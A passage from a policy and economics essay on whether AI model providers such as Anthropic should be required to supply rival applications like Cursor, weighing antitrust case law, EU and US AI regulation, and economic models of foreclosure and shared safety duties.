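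Federal legislation could also prevent states from requiring neutral access. A House draft from June would bar them for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A neutrality rule might survive that ban because it governs the sale of models, not their development. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, apparently more broadly. That draft could leave Congress as the only American legislature able to require neutrality.

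## The case for relying on competition and antitrust law

Even if Congress never passes a neutrality rule, Cursor can still buy models from Anthropic's competitors, and some people think that is enough protection. A provider that turns away a good customer loses revenue to a competitor, so it will rarely do so without a good reason. Antitrust law can deal with a provider so dominant that its customers have nowhere else to go.

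### Why cutting off a rival may not work

In March 2026 Brookings argued that a refusal to sell ruins a rival only if the rival has no alternative, and that application makers had several. Programmers had just noticed a jump in the quality of AI-written code, which came from Anthropic's Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 at around the same time. A coding application that lost access to Claude that month could have rebuilt on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.

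It could also have used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's help. Brookings mentions GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, which wrote code about as well as the American models at a much lower price. Large businesses made little use of such models, but Martin Casado of the venture capital firm a16z estimated an 80% chance that a startup seeking his firm's money used a Chinese one. That seems to conflict with the Y Combinator class in which nearly every startup depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, unless many startups use both kinds of model.

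Providers also need the revenue. Brookings cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that AI products must bring in another $650 billion a year for investors to earn a 10% return on expected infrastructure. A company under that pressure can't casually give up a customer as large as Cursor. But the same pressure gives it a reason to compete with Cursor, because if models are becoming interchangeable, selling access to them will earn thin margins and providers will look for profits in applications.

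The more serious difficulty is that the three leading suppliers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all sell coding tools now, so all three might prefer Cursor to disappear. Even then, each would be tempted to supply Cursor if the other two refused. Google, for example, could win all of Cursor's spending, though its own coding tool, Antigravity, might gain fewer users.

Brookings concludes that exclusion might well fail in today's market, but it still supports the Vanderbilt proposal for a neutrality rule because it doesn't want to rely on "blind hope" that exclusion will keep failing. That position is reasonable, but the rule would change little while the leading models are close substitutes. It would matter much more if one provider pulled well ahead.

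### The single monopoly profit argument

Even a provider with no competitors might gain nothing by excluding a rival application. Scholars at the University of Chicago popularized this argument in the mid-twentieth century. They reasoned that a chain of products yields only one monopoly profit, and that whoever controls the essential input can collect all of that profit through the price it charges for the input.

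Suppose a coding application is worth 100 to each user. Supplying the model costs the provider 10 per user, and running its own application costs another 20. If the provider serves the user itself and charges 100, it earns 70. It can also sell the model to a rival application, which charges the user 100.

| Who serves the user | Price of the model | Cost of running the application | Rival's profit | Provider's profit |
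|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | none | 20 | none | 70 |
| A rival with the same costs | 80 | 20 | 0 | 70 |
| A rival with lower costs | 80 | 15 | 5 | 70 |
| A rival with lower costs | 83 | 15 | 2 | 73 |

Selling the model at 80 earns the provider as much as serving the user itself, so it has no reason to exclude a rival that is just as efficient. A rival with costs of 15 saves 5 per user, and the provider can take a share of that saving by raising its price a little, but not if it refuses to sell. A rival with costs of 25 couldn't afford to pay 80 and would leave the market even if the provider didn't exclude it.

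If this argument held for Anthropic, it would remove much of the doubt about the company's motives. If Anthropic suspended Cursor on safety grounds, its stated reason would be believable because the company would have nothing to gain from inventing one.

### When excluding a rival does pay

The provider in the example can charge 80 for its model. If a regulator or a long contract caps the price at 40, the provider earns only 30 by selling the model but still earns 70 by serving the user itself. It then gains 40 for every user who moves to its own application after a cut-off. A neutrality rule with regulated prices could therefore create the motive for exclusion that it was meant to control, and a provider that couldn't refuse service might lower its quality instead. Ramzanali and Rajan's proposal avoids this problem because it doesn't cap prices, but it leaves the provider free to charge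 80.

Competition can also hold the price down. If OpenAI sold a comparable model for 40, Anthropic couldn't charge Cursor 80 for Claude. Cursor could then survive a cut-off by switching to OpenAI's model, but Anthropic would still gain from any users who left Cursor for Claude Code to keep using Claude.

A provider may also fear that a customer will develop a competing model. An application with many users has the money and experience to train one. Suppose this competition would lower the price of access from 80 to 30 per user each year, and the provider's profit from 70 to 20. If excluding the application now reduces the chance that it trains a model from 40% to 20%, exclusion is worth an average of 10 per user each year. That is more than the 3 the provider could have earned from sharing the rival's savings.

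The last problem is that users provide data as well as revenue. When programmers use Claude Code, Anthropic can learn which suggestions they keep and which they delete. When they use Cursor, Cursor may keep that information to itself. If the information is worth 8 per user, serving the user directly is worth 78 to the provider. Even the cheaper rival can't match that, since the most it could pay for the model is 85, which would leave the provider with 75. This kind of exclusion isn't necessarily bad for the public, because the data might produce a better product, but the data also makes the provider's lead harder to overcome.

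All three conditions seem plausible in coding. The argument also fits the AI market poorly because it applies to a monopolist, while the argument about switching applies to a competitive market. The AI market has three large providers whose models differ somewhat, so neither argument fully applies.

### What vertical integration gains and loses

In the example, the price of the model only moves money between two companies, but a price can also affect how good the product is. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a mathematical model with a provider, a separate application company, and a second provider that arrives later. The application company has to adapt the AI model to its product by writing instructions, connecting tools and testing the results. If it pays a fee whenever people use the AI model, it keeps less of the benefit of a better product,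 so it puts less effort into adaptation.

Combining the provider and the application company removes the fee. The combined firm adapts its model more thoroughly and learns more from its users, but it is committed to that model even if the newcomer's would be cheaper to adapt. Xu and colleagues find that integration benefits both the companies and their users when experience with one AI model makes further adaptation much easier. When that effect is weak, integration can leave them worse off because the loss of choice matters more.

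This supports leaving Anthropic free to sell Claude Code. It is weaker evidence of how Anthropic would treat Cursor, because the analysis includes only one application company and therefore no rival to cut off.

It also casts doubt on how easily customers can switch. An application company learns a model's strengths and typical mistakes, and some of that knowledge is useless with another model. Cursor could move its users from Claude to GPT in an afternoon, but its product might be worse for months. In the analysis, a provider sometimes charges a low fee at first so that the customer builds up this experience and stays. A company that works with several models from the beginning loses less by switching, but it must pay to adapt each of them.

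Rules can also have unexpected effects on prices. Xu and colleagues show that forcing a provider to publish everything that helps customers adapt its model can make it raise its fee, because it no longer expects to keep those customers once a competitor arrives, and users can end up worse off. A duty to supply rivals is a different kind of rule, but providers would presumably adjust their prices to that too.

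### American law on refusing a rival

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids a company to monopolise a market. To win a monopolisation case, a plaintiff must show that the company has monopoly power and gained or kept it through anticompetitive conduct. Refusing to supply a competitor seldom counts as anticompetitive conduct. The leading modern decision on such refusals is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), usually called *Trinko*.

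In 1996, Congress required established local telephone companies to share their networks with competitors. In New York, Verizon therefore had to let AT&T and others send orders through its computer systems, which they needed to connect their own customers. In late 1999, the competitors complained that many of their orders were going unfilled. After federal and state regulators investigated, Verizon paid $3 million to the US Treasury, became liable for $10 million to its competitors, and had to report regularly on its performance. The day after Verizon settled with the federal regulator, a New York law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T filed an antitrust suit alleging that Verizon had served competitors' customers late or not at all to discourage people from leaving Verizon.

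The Court ruled against the law firm. It held that Verizon's failure to meet its duties under the 1996 law wasn't an antitrust violation, and that older antitrust cases gave Verizon no duty to help its rivals. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that forced sharing can weaken both the monopolist's and its rivals' incentive to invest. He added that it requires judges to set prices and terms, which they do badly, and brings competitors together to negotiate, which can lead to collusion. In this case, regulators had already dealt with the problem. Three justices agreed with the result only because they thought AT&T, not its customer, should have brought the suit.

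The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing*, a 1985 case about a Colorado resort. One company owned three of the area's four ski mountains and had long sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The larger company demanded a bigger share of the proceeds, then cancelled the ticket. It also refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full retail price. The Court upheld a verdict against the company because it had apparently given up profitable sales to weaken a competitor. In *Trinko*, the Court described that case as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. It noted that Verizon had never dealt with its rivals voluntarily, that the law made Verizon sell them access at a price based on cost, and that Verizon didn't offer such access to the public.

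A coding company that Anthropic cut off would have a stronger case than the law firm on each of those points. Anthropic chose to sell Claude to such companies, at prices it set, and sells the same access to thousands of others. No regulator oversees access to models, and the Court said that antitrust law is most valuable where no regulation serves the same purpose.

The company would still have to prove monopoly power. Anthropic's 40% share of business spending on model access is well below what American courts usually require, and Anthropic's best defence would be the existence of GPT and Gemini. Anthropic could also defend the cut-off as a safety measure. Judges would then have to decide whether an AI company's safety concerns were genuine, which is the sort of technical supervision the Court wanted them to avoid.

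Because the Court in *Trinko* gave so much weight to existing regulation, a new neutrality law with its own regulator could make judges even less willing to apply antitrust law to model providers. Congress would need to be confident that the regulator could police providers without help from antitrust law.

A provider could also keep supplying a rival but make its business unprofitable. In the coding example, it could sell the model for 80 and lower the price of its own application to 90. The rival with costs of 15 would then lose 5 on every user, even though it is the more efficient company. *linkLine*, the Supreme Court's 2009 decision on AT&T's wholesale prices, leaves the rival little remedy. WilmerHale's *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* explains that the rival has to prove either that the provider had an antitrust duty to supply it, or that the provider's retail price was predatory, which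 roughly means below cost. A price of 90 is far above the provider's costs of 30, so it would not be predatory.

### What European law covers

The Digital Markets Act goes further than American law, but it covers only a fixed list of services, including search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants. It normally applies to companies with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the European Union, along with a high turnover or market value. Selling access to an AI model isn't on the list. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, points out that the Act doesn't cover a standalone AI service outside the listed categories, however important it becomes.

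The European Commission's decision not to extend the Act to generative AI was a little less final than Ramzanali and Wheeler implied. Its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published in April, found no need to amend the Act for now. It noted that AI built into a service already under the Act may be covered, and said the Commission would consider whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants. That category fits ChatGPT much better than it fits the sale of GPT to other companies. The Commission's *DMA Review* lists several concerns about AI, including access to data and cloud computing, and large platforms favouring their own AI services, but it doesn't list a model provider's refusal to supply an application.

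On December 8, 2026, the European Commission brought cloud computing under the Digital Markets Act for the first time. According to its *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, which both resell AI models, have six months to comply. They will have to let customers switch between software services offered through their clouds and move their data elsewhere, but few of the Act's other duties suit cloud computing, according to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026). The switching rule might help a customer of Amazon's Bedrock replace Claude with another model, but it wouldn't stop Anthropic from withdrawing Claude, because the duty falls on Amazon.

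Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, has signalled further investigations of AI and cloud services, and may try to make cloud companies let customers use competitors at the same time, according to The News International's *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (2026). Such a requirement would directly support multi-homing without forcing any provider to supply a rival.

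Europe's ordinary competition law can apply to companies the Act does not cover. The Commission has opened a case against Meta for barring other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp, and in April 2026 it sent Meta new charges that could lead to an order reversing the ban while the case continues. An application maker cut off from a model would make a similar complaint, but would have to show that the provider was dominant. The Commission has generally considered dominance unlikely below a market share of 40%, and Anthropic's share is close to that.

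### Shopping for the laxest policy

Competition can also restrain careless or dishonest enforcement. A provider's contracts usually limit what it must pay for a wrongful suspension, but other customers can still leave when they hear about it. If Anthropic became known for inventing safety problems at rival companies, application makers would have good reason to build on GPT or Gemini instead.

Unfortunately, customers can leave a provider over a good rule as easily as over a bad one. If two providers are equally capable and only one checks the identity of anyone doing security research, that provider will lose attackers, honest developers and some application makers to the other, just as the gateway Careful lost users to Cheap. A provider could require both gateways to screen their users, but there is no supplier above the providers that could require the same of them.

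It is unclear how often customers choose a provider for its lax rules, but large customers have the power to do so. Brookings used the US Department of Defense, which was then considering leaving Anthropic, as an example of a customer that can switch. A customer that large can threaten to leave over a safety rule as well as a high price.

Gateways make this kind of shopping easy for individuals, because someone whom OpenAI has banned can often try another company's model from the same account. OpenAI's approval rule can make gateways align their bans for OpenAI's models, but it doesn't cover Claude or Gemini. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model such as GLM-5, its developer, Zhipu, can't monitor what they do with it or suspend them. This makes GLM-5 a dependable alternative both for companies that Anthropic has treated unfairly and for those it was right to cut off.

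Some customers want strict rules. A hospital or bank may avoid a provider that tolerates abuse, since a scandal could damage the customer's own reputation. Policy shopping also does less harm when the strictest provider has by far the most capable model, because offenders who leave get a weaker one. But honest application makers also have the poorest alternatives in that case. When the leading models are nearly equal, an application maker such as Cursor can switch providers if Anthropic treats it badly, but offenders can switch too, so Anthropic's rules do the least to protect everyone else.

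If every provider had to enforce the same minimum safety rules, customers could switch providers over price or unfair treatment without escaping those rules. Providers would find it risky to agree on the rules among themselves, because American courts are much more suspicious of competitors who refuse a customer together than of one company acting alone. An agreement to ban the same dangerous customers could lead to an antitrust suit.

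## The case for safety duties set by law at each layer

A legislature could impose the same minimum safety rules on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google without the antitrust risk of an agreement among them. It could also give resellers and application makers their own duties, so a gateway that ignored abuse would answer to a regulator as well as to its supplier.

Supporters of this approach think contracts are the wrong place for rules that protect the public. A provider can waive its usage policy for a valuable customer, and the victims of a cyberattack can't enforce a contract between OpenAI and a gateway. Most of the promises are also made to the provider, not by it. Cursor promises Anthropic that its users will follow the usage policy, but Anthropic promises Cursor very little about how safely Claude will behave.

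### How responsibility gets lost between companies

When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible. Scholars call this the problem of "many hands". In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argued that AI services make the problem harder because the contributors now belong to separate companies. One of their examples is exam-supervision software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition service and was sold to universities. If such software wrongly accused a student of cheating, the university, the software company and Amazon could each blame the other two.

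Cobbe and colleagues take accountability to mean that a company has to explain its conduct to someone, such as a regulator, who can impose consequences. The regulator first has to find out which companies were involved, and the companies themselves may not know. Each one knows its own suppliers and customers but may know little about companies a step or two further along the chain, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon". The chain also keeps changing as companies switch suppliers and update their systems. Researchers have documented few of these business relationships, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), so legislators have to assign duties with limited knowledge of who supplies whom.

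Cobbe and colleagues also argue that providers arrange these chains to keep control while limiting their own legal risk. Anthropic's contracts, which include broad suspension powers and indemnities, fit that description.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed to a risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have prevented. By that test, OpenAI would be responsible for testing GPT before release, a gateway for knowing who its customers are, and an application maker for the tools it connects to the model. Some risks would still be hard to assign because they appear only when two companies' systems work together. Companies may also withhold what they know about risks for commercial reasons, and they have more reason to when the next company in the chain is a competitor.

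### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI models and for the "AI systems" that companies build with them. For example, Claude is a model, and a recruitment tool that uses it to rank job applicants is a system.

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give separate documentation to companies that build on the model. The documentation for these companies covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, technical requirements and the kind of data used in training, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers must supply it without being asked. Anthropic therefore has to tell Cursor about Claude's limitations, even though the two compete, but Article 53 doesn't require it to give Cursor access to Claude.

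Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations (ten trillion trillion calculations), and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These risks include those arising from how people use a model, so Article 55 could give Anthropic a legal reason to suspend a careless customer, but it has no rule for cases where that customer is also a competitor.

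Article 25 covers systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, such as tools for hiring or judging creditworthiness. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) explains that a company takes on a provider's full duties if it sells such a system under its own name, substantially modifies it, or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. For example, a recruitment firm that bought a general chatbot and marketed it for ranking applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system. The model's developer would keep its own duties for the model.

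A company that modifies a model can also become a model provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, which aren't legally binding, this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a company could use up to 10²⁵ to change it without becoming a provider. If it used more, it would have to document only its own changes. Nearly everyone who adapts a model stays below the threshold, but computing power is a poor measure of danger here, since a company can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests with a tiny fraction of that amount.

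This scheme doesn't cover resellers well. When one company builds another's model into a system, the model's developer keeps the model duties and the system's builder takes on the system duties, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A gateway that only passes calls on to GPT hasn't developed a model and may not have built a system, so it seems to have almost no safety duties under the Act. Cursor doesn't have many either, because writing code isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If someone used Cursor to write malicious software, the Act's main safety duties would fall on the model's provider.

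### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them with a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They did not change the timetable for model providers.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
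| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models, including Articles 53 and 55 |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties with fines |
| August 2, 2027 | The same duties for models already on sale before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

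Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 25 is in the third section, so the recruitment firm in the example has another year before it takes on a provider's duties. For now, the EU regulates the top of the chain much more than the rest.

### American state laws stop at the developer

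The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), signed that September, applies to "frontier developers", which it defines as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

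SB 53 doesn't cover resellers or application makers unless they train such models themselves. If a gateway discovered that a customer had used GPT in a deadly attack, it could report the incident, as any member of the public can, but the law wouldn't require it to. OpenAI would have to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

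SB 53 can still affect resellers indirectly. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish any general restrictions on the model's use. If the developer promises to monitor resellers in its plan for catastrophic risks, it must keep that promise. But the developer decides whether to make the promise, and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the law doesn't make developers liable for downstream harm.

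New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also places its duties on those who have trained a frontier model, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, although its reference to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state might seem to include resellers. Amendments signed in March 2026 adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's limit is $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a company with revenue in the billions.

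Neither state therefore assigns duties at each layer. American telecom law goes further by giving the carriers that pass on calls some duties of their own against illegal robocalls.

### How a weak duty can make a product less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show that regulating application makers can make products less safe. Lawmakers might prefer this approach because application makers know what their products are for.

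The game has a regulator, a model provider and an application maker. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The two companies then agree on how to share the revenue. Next, the provider develops the model to some level of safety, which the application maker can raise but can't lower. If either company pulls out, neither earns anything.

In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the product's final level of safety, while each additional improvement costs more than the last. The table applies the paper's formulas to several kinds of rule. It multiplies the paper's units by 100 and assumes that the companies split the revenue equally. A final safety level of 50 brings in revenue of 50, and a company that raises safety by 25 pays 25²/100, or 6.25.

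| Minimum set by the regulator | Safety after the provider's work | Final safety | Provider's profit | Application maker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| 49 for the application maker | 0 | 49 | 24.5 | 0.49 |
| 100 for the application maker | 29 | 100 | 41 | 0 |
| 50 for the provider | 50 | 75 | 12.5 | 31.25 |
| 50 for the provider, 100 for the application maker | 50 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

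Without rules, each company raises safety by 25 and stops, because a further point would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. A minimum of 49 for the application maker is below the 50 that the product already reaches, but it lets the provider spend nothing on safety and still collect half the revenue, because the application maker must reach 49 or leave the market. Without the rule, a provider that spent nothing would have collected only 12.5, because the application maker would have stopped at 25.

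Any minimum between 37.5 and 50 has this effect when the companies split the revenue equally. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any revenue split that gives each company a share, some minimum will backfire in this version of the game. In their own calculation for a minimum of 49, the companies choose the split that maximises their combined profit. The provider gets about 88% of the revenue and does half of the safety work, the application maker makes no profit, and safety still falls to 49.

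Duties on both companies work much better. In the last row, safety doubles and each company earns more than it would without any rules. The companies couldn't rely on a promise to behave this way, because once the provider had paid to reach 50, the application maker would prefer to stop at 75 and earn 31.25. A provider that expected this would do less safety work. A legal minimum lets each company count on the other, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

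Stricter rules help both companies only up to a point. If the regulator divides the work equally between them, both gain from any final minimum between 50 and 150. Above 150, they would be better off without rules, and above 200, they would leave the market. Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 versions of the game in which companies invest in performance as well as safety, and found both the backfiring and the shared gains.

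The game simplifies the AI market in important ways. In the game, the provider doesn't sell a competing application, the regulator catches every violation, and customers pay more for safer products. Customers may not pay for safety when the harm falls on other people, and companies would then have less to gain from strict rules. The companies in the game also can't bind each other by contract, but Anthropic can require Cursor to meet a standard and suspend it for failing, so a contract can sometimes substitute for a law. Cursor has no comparable power over Anthropic, though, and a law could bind them both.

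Even with these limits, the result is a useful warning against regulating only the companies nearest the public. The EU and the two American states currently have the opposite arrangement, closer to the fourth row. In the game, that arrangement makes products safer than having no rules, but it leaves the application maker free to do less than it could.

### Slow laws and small companies

OpenAI announced its approval rule for gateways in October 2026 and put it into force 30 days later. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and its high-risk rules won't apply until the end of 2027. One reason for the latest delay is that the organisations writing the technical standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

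Fixed thresholds can also become outdated. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). Those models fall below the threshold in SB 53, only a year after California adopted it. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, but the legislature would have to change them. Federal officials may also try to block state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

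Small companies may struggle to afford compliance. The European Commission estimates that meeting the high-risk rules will cost between €23,850 and €40,400 for certain systems, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). Cursor could pay that easily, but a startup with two employees and several products might not survive it. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Digital Omnibus gave companies more time but did not fix the excessive demands on high-risk systems.

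Supporters of legal duties can reply that a statute doesn't have to contain every detail. New York's financial regulator will be able to write rules under the RAISE Act, and the European Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the computing threshold. This is a good answer to the problem of outdated thresholds but a less convincing one on speed, since even a regulator usually has to consult before it changes a rule, and a provider that discovers a new kind of attack needs to respond the same day. A law could set the minimum and leave the provider free to act faster, although the provider would then keep some of the discretion that worries its competitors.

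Supporters can answer concerns about cost by citing ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, which says that most applications aren't high-risk and that the Digital Omnibus simplifies the duties of smaller organisations. Duties on the model provider can also lower compliance costs downstream. If Anthropic has to test Claude and share what it learns, a hundred small companies don't each have to repeat the work. In the game, the application maker earns no profit when it alone has to meet a minimum of 100, but it earns 25 when the provider has to do its share.

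Exempting small resellers altogether would be risky. A gateway needs few employees to serve thousands of anonymous users, and if the law exempted small gateways from screening, offenders would move to them just as they moved from Careful to Cheap. A better exemption would depend on what a gateway sells. A two-person gateway offering OpenAI's Astra would have to identify its customers, while a much larger one offering only a translation model might not.

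## When a provider gains by enforcing against a rival

Even with legal duties at every layer, Anthropic would still do much of the day-to-day enforcement against companies like Cursor. If Cursor broke the usage policy, Anthropic would have reason to suspend it both to stop the harm and to win some of its users for Claude Code. With a customer that doesn't compete with it, Anthropic would have only the first reason. Whether a profit-seeking provider would enforce its rules evenly depends on how much the rival's users are worth to it and what it would lose by trying to win them.

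### How a firm profits from a rival's higher costs

In predatory pricing, a large firm sells at a loss until a competitor gives up, then raises its prices. This is expensive, because the large firm loses money faster than its smaller competitor and the later profits may never come. Salop and Scheffman pointed out in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can often do better by raising its competitors' costs. It doesn't have to sell at a loss, and it can gain even if the competitors survive, because a competitor with higher costs sells less.

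One of Salop and Scheffman's examples is a mandatory product standard, which can exclude competitors while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. A safety rule could work the same way. Suppose a provider that sells its own coding application requires every coding application that uses its model to verify users' identities. The provider's own users already have verified accounts, so complying costs it $1 per user, while its rivals have to spend $5. If the rivals raise their prices by $3 to recover part of that, the provider can do the same and earn $2 more per user without attracting anyone new. In Salop and Scheffman's analysis, such a strategy is profitable if it raises the price the firm can charge for its existing output by more than it raises the firm's average cost.

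The provider in this example gains at its rivals' expense even though it applies the same rule to everybody, including itself. The rule may still be justified, since identity checks might prevent a good deal of abuse. But a provider that enforces its policy evenly may have written it to suit its own product.

*Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) found that a firm doesn't necessarily need market power in the classical sense to gain by raising its rivals' costs. Anthropic's share of the market for model access is probably too small for an American monopolisation case, but it could still be large enough to make such a strategy worthwhile.

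### Why a refusal to sell may not last

A rival can face higher costs after a cut-off even if it finds another supplier. If Anthropic stopped selling to Cursor, OpenAI and Google would have one fewer competitor for Cursor's business and could charge it more. Claude Code would then compete against a more expensive Cursor. *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure* (Ordover, Saloner and Salop, 1990) tests claims like this with a complete model of vertical mergers and shows that foreclosure can result when every firm acts in its own interest.

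Critics doubted that the supplier would stick to its refusal. Suppose OpenAI and Google raised the price they charge Cursor from 40 to 50. Anthropic could then win Cursor back by offering 49, and would be tempted to if the sale earned more than it cost Claude Code. OpenAI and Google would expect this, so they might never raise the price.

Riordan's *Competitive Effects of Vertical Integration* (2005) describes several ways around this problem. A supplier can build a reputation for never selling to competitors, or make its product incompatible with theirs. Suppliers are also less tempted to resume sales when their products differ, because a small price cut then wins fewer customers. GPT, Claude and Gemini differ somewhat, so a refusal by one of their makers is more believable than it would be if the models were identical.

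The evidence from other industries is mixed. In Riordan's review, cable companies that owned television channels were less likely to carry some competing channels, and an oil refiner with its own petrol stations charged higher wholesale prices in cities where it competed more with independent stations. But in cement and concrete, prices tended to fall as local markets became more vertically integrated. Exclusion can be profitable in theory, but that doesn't mean integrated firms usually practise it.

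### Besanson's model of worse service

A supplier can also keep selling to its rivals but serve them badly. Rey and Tirole (2006), in *A Primer on Foreclosure*, mention the computer systems that major airlines developed and travel agents once used to book flights. Smaller airlines appeared to pay high prices for access while their flights got poor positions on the screen. Few agents looked far beyond the first flights they saw, so airlines with poor positions lost many bookings.

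*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models the same choice for AI. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, and providers sell it through their APIs. In the paper's model, one provider sells access and also runs its own application. Several identical rivals build applications on the provider's technology, and consumers choose among all the applications.

The provider first sets the price of access and the quality of service (such as speed, reliability and features) for its own application and for its rivals. The rivals see these terms and decide whether to enter the market. Each company then decides how much work to put into its application and what to charge, and consumers choose. An application's quality is a weighted average of the quality of the provider's service and the work its maker puts in.

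Better service brings in more rivals, who pay for access, but it also improves their applications, which then take users from the provider's own. Service costs money too, and each improvement costs more than the last. Besanson's solution uses six quantities:

- *a*, the share of an application's quality that comes from inference
- *m*, the provider's profit margin on its own application
- *S*, the market share of that application
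- *r*, the market share of each rival
- *c*, a number that measures how quickly the cost of service rises
- *R*, the price of access, times the probability that a rival enters, times the elasticity of entry (how strongly entry responds to the quality of service)

The provider's own application gets service of *a* × *m* × *S* × (1 − *S*) ÷ *c*. The rivals' service, *q*, is the value that satisfies this equation:

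*c* × *q* = *R* ÷ *q* − *a* × *m* × *S* × *r*

The left side is the cost of improving the rivals' service a little further. On the right, *R* ÷ *q* is the extra access revenue from that improvement, and the last term is the profit the provider's own application loses. Together, the two results mean that the provider serves itself better than its rivals whenever *a* × *m* × *S* × (1 − *S* + *r*) is greater than *R* ÷ *q*.

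In this example, the cost parameter is 1, the inference share is 0.8 and the margin is 1. The provider's application has half the market, and each rival has a tenth. The provider gives itself service of 0.2. The table shows the service its rivals get as the access revenue at stake increases. The last column shows the service they would get from a provider with no application of its own.

| *R* | Provider's own service | Rivals' service | Gap | Rivals' service from a provider with no application |
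|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.200 | 0.082 | 0.118 | 0.100 |
| 0.04 | 0.200 | 0.181 | 0.019 | 0.200 |
| 0.048 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.219 |

When *R* is four times as large, the gap shrinks from 0.118 to 0.019, because poor service drives away more revenue. The gap disappears at 0.048.

Most of the gap in the first row doesn't come from rivalry, though. Even a provider with nothing to gain from weakening these customers would give them service of only 0.1, because better service wouldn't bring in enough revenue to justify the cost. Competition lowers their service by a further 18% in the first row and by about 10% in the second. So a regulator who finds that a provider serves itself much better than its customers has found unequal treatment, but might be wrong about the reason.

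Besanson also considers how a provider's incentives change over time. Early on, a provider has reason to treat application makers well so that they build on its model. Once they have adapted their products and switching has become expensive, it can give them worse service until they are almost ready to leave. Worse service also gives a rival less reason to improve its own product, so the rival falls further behind than the drop in service alone would cause.

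Customers who can switch easily are safer. Besanson's elasticity of entry counts rivals that move to another provider as well as those that close down, so easier multi-homing raises *R* and improves the service rivals get. A rival can also protect itself by making what Riordan calls "a deal with the devil", paying its competitor a generous price for an input so that the competitor has a reason to keep it in business.

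### What the calibration can support

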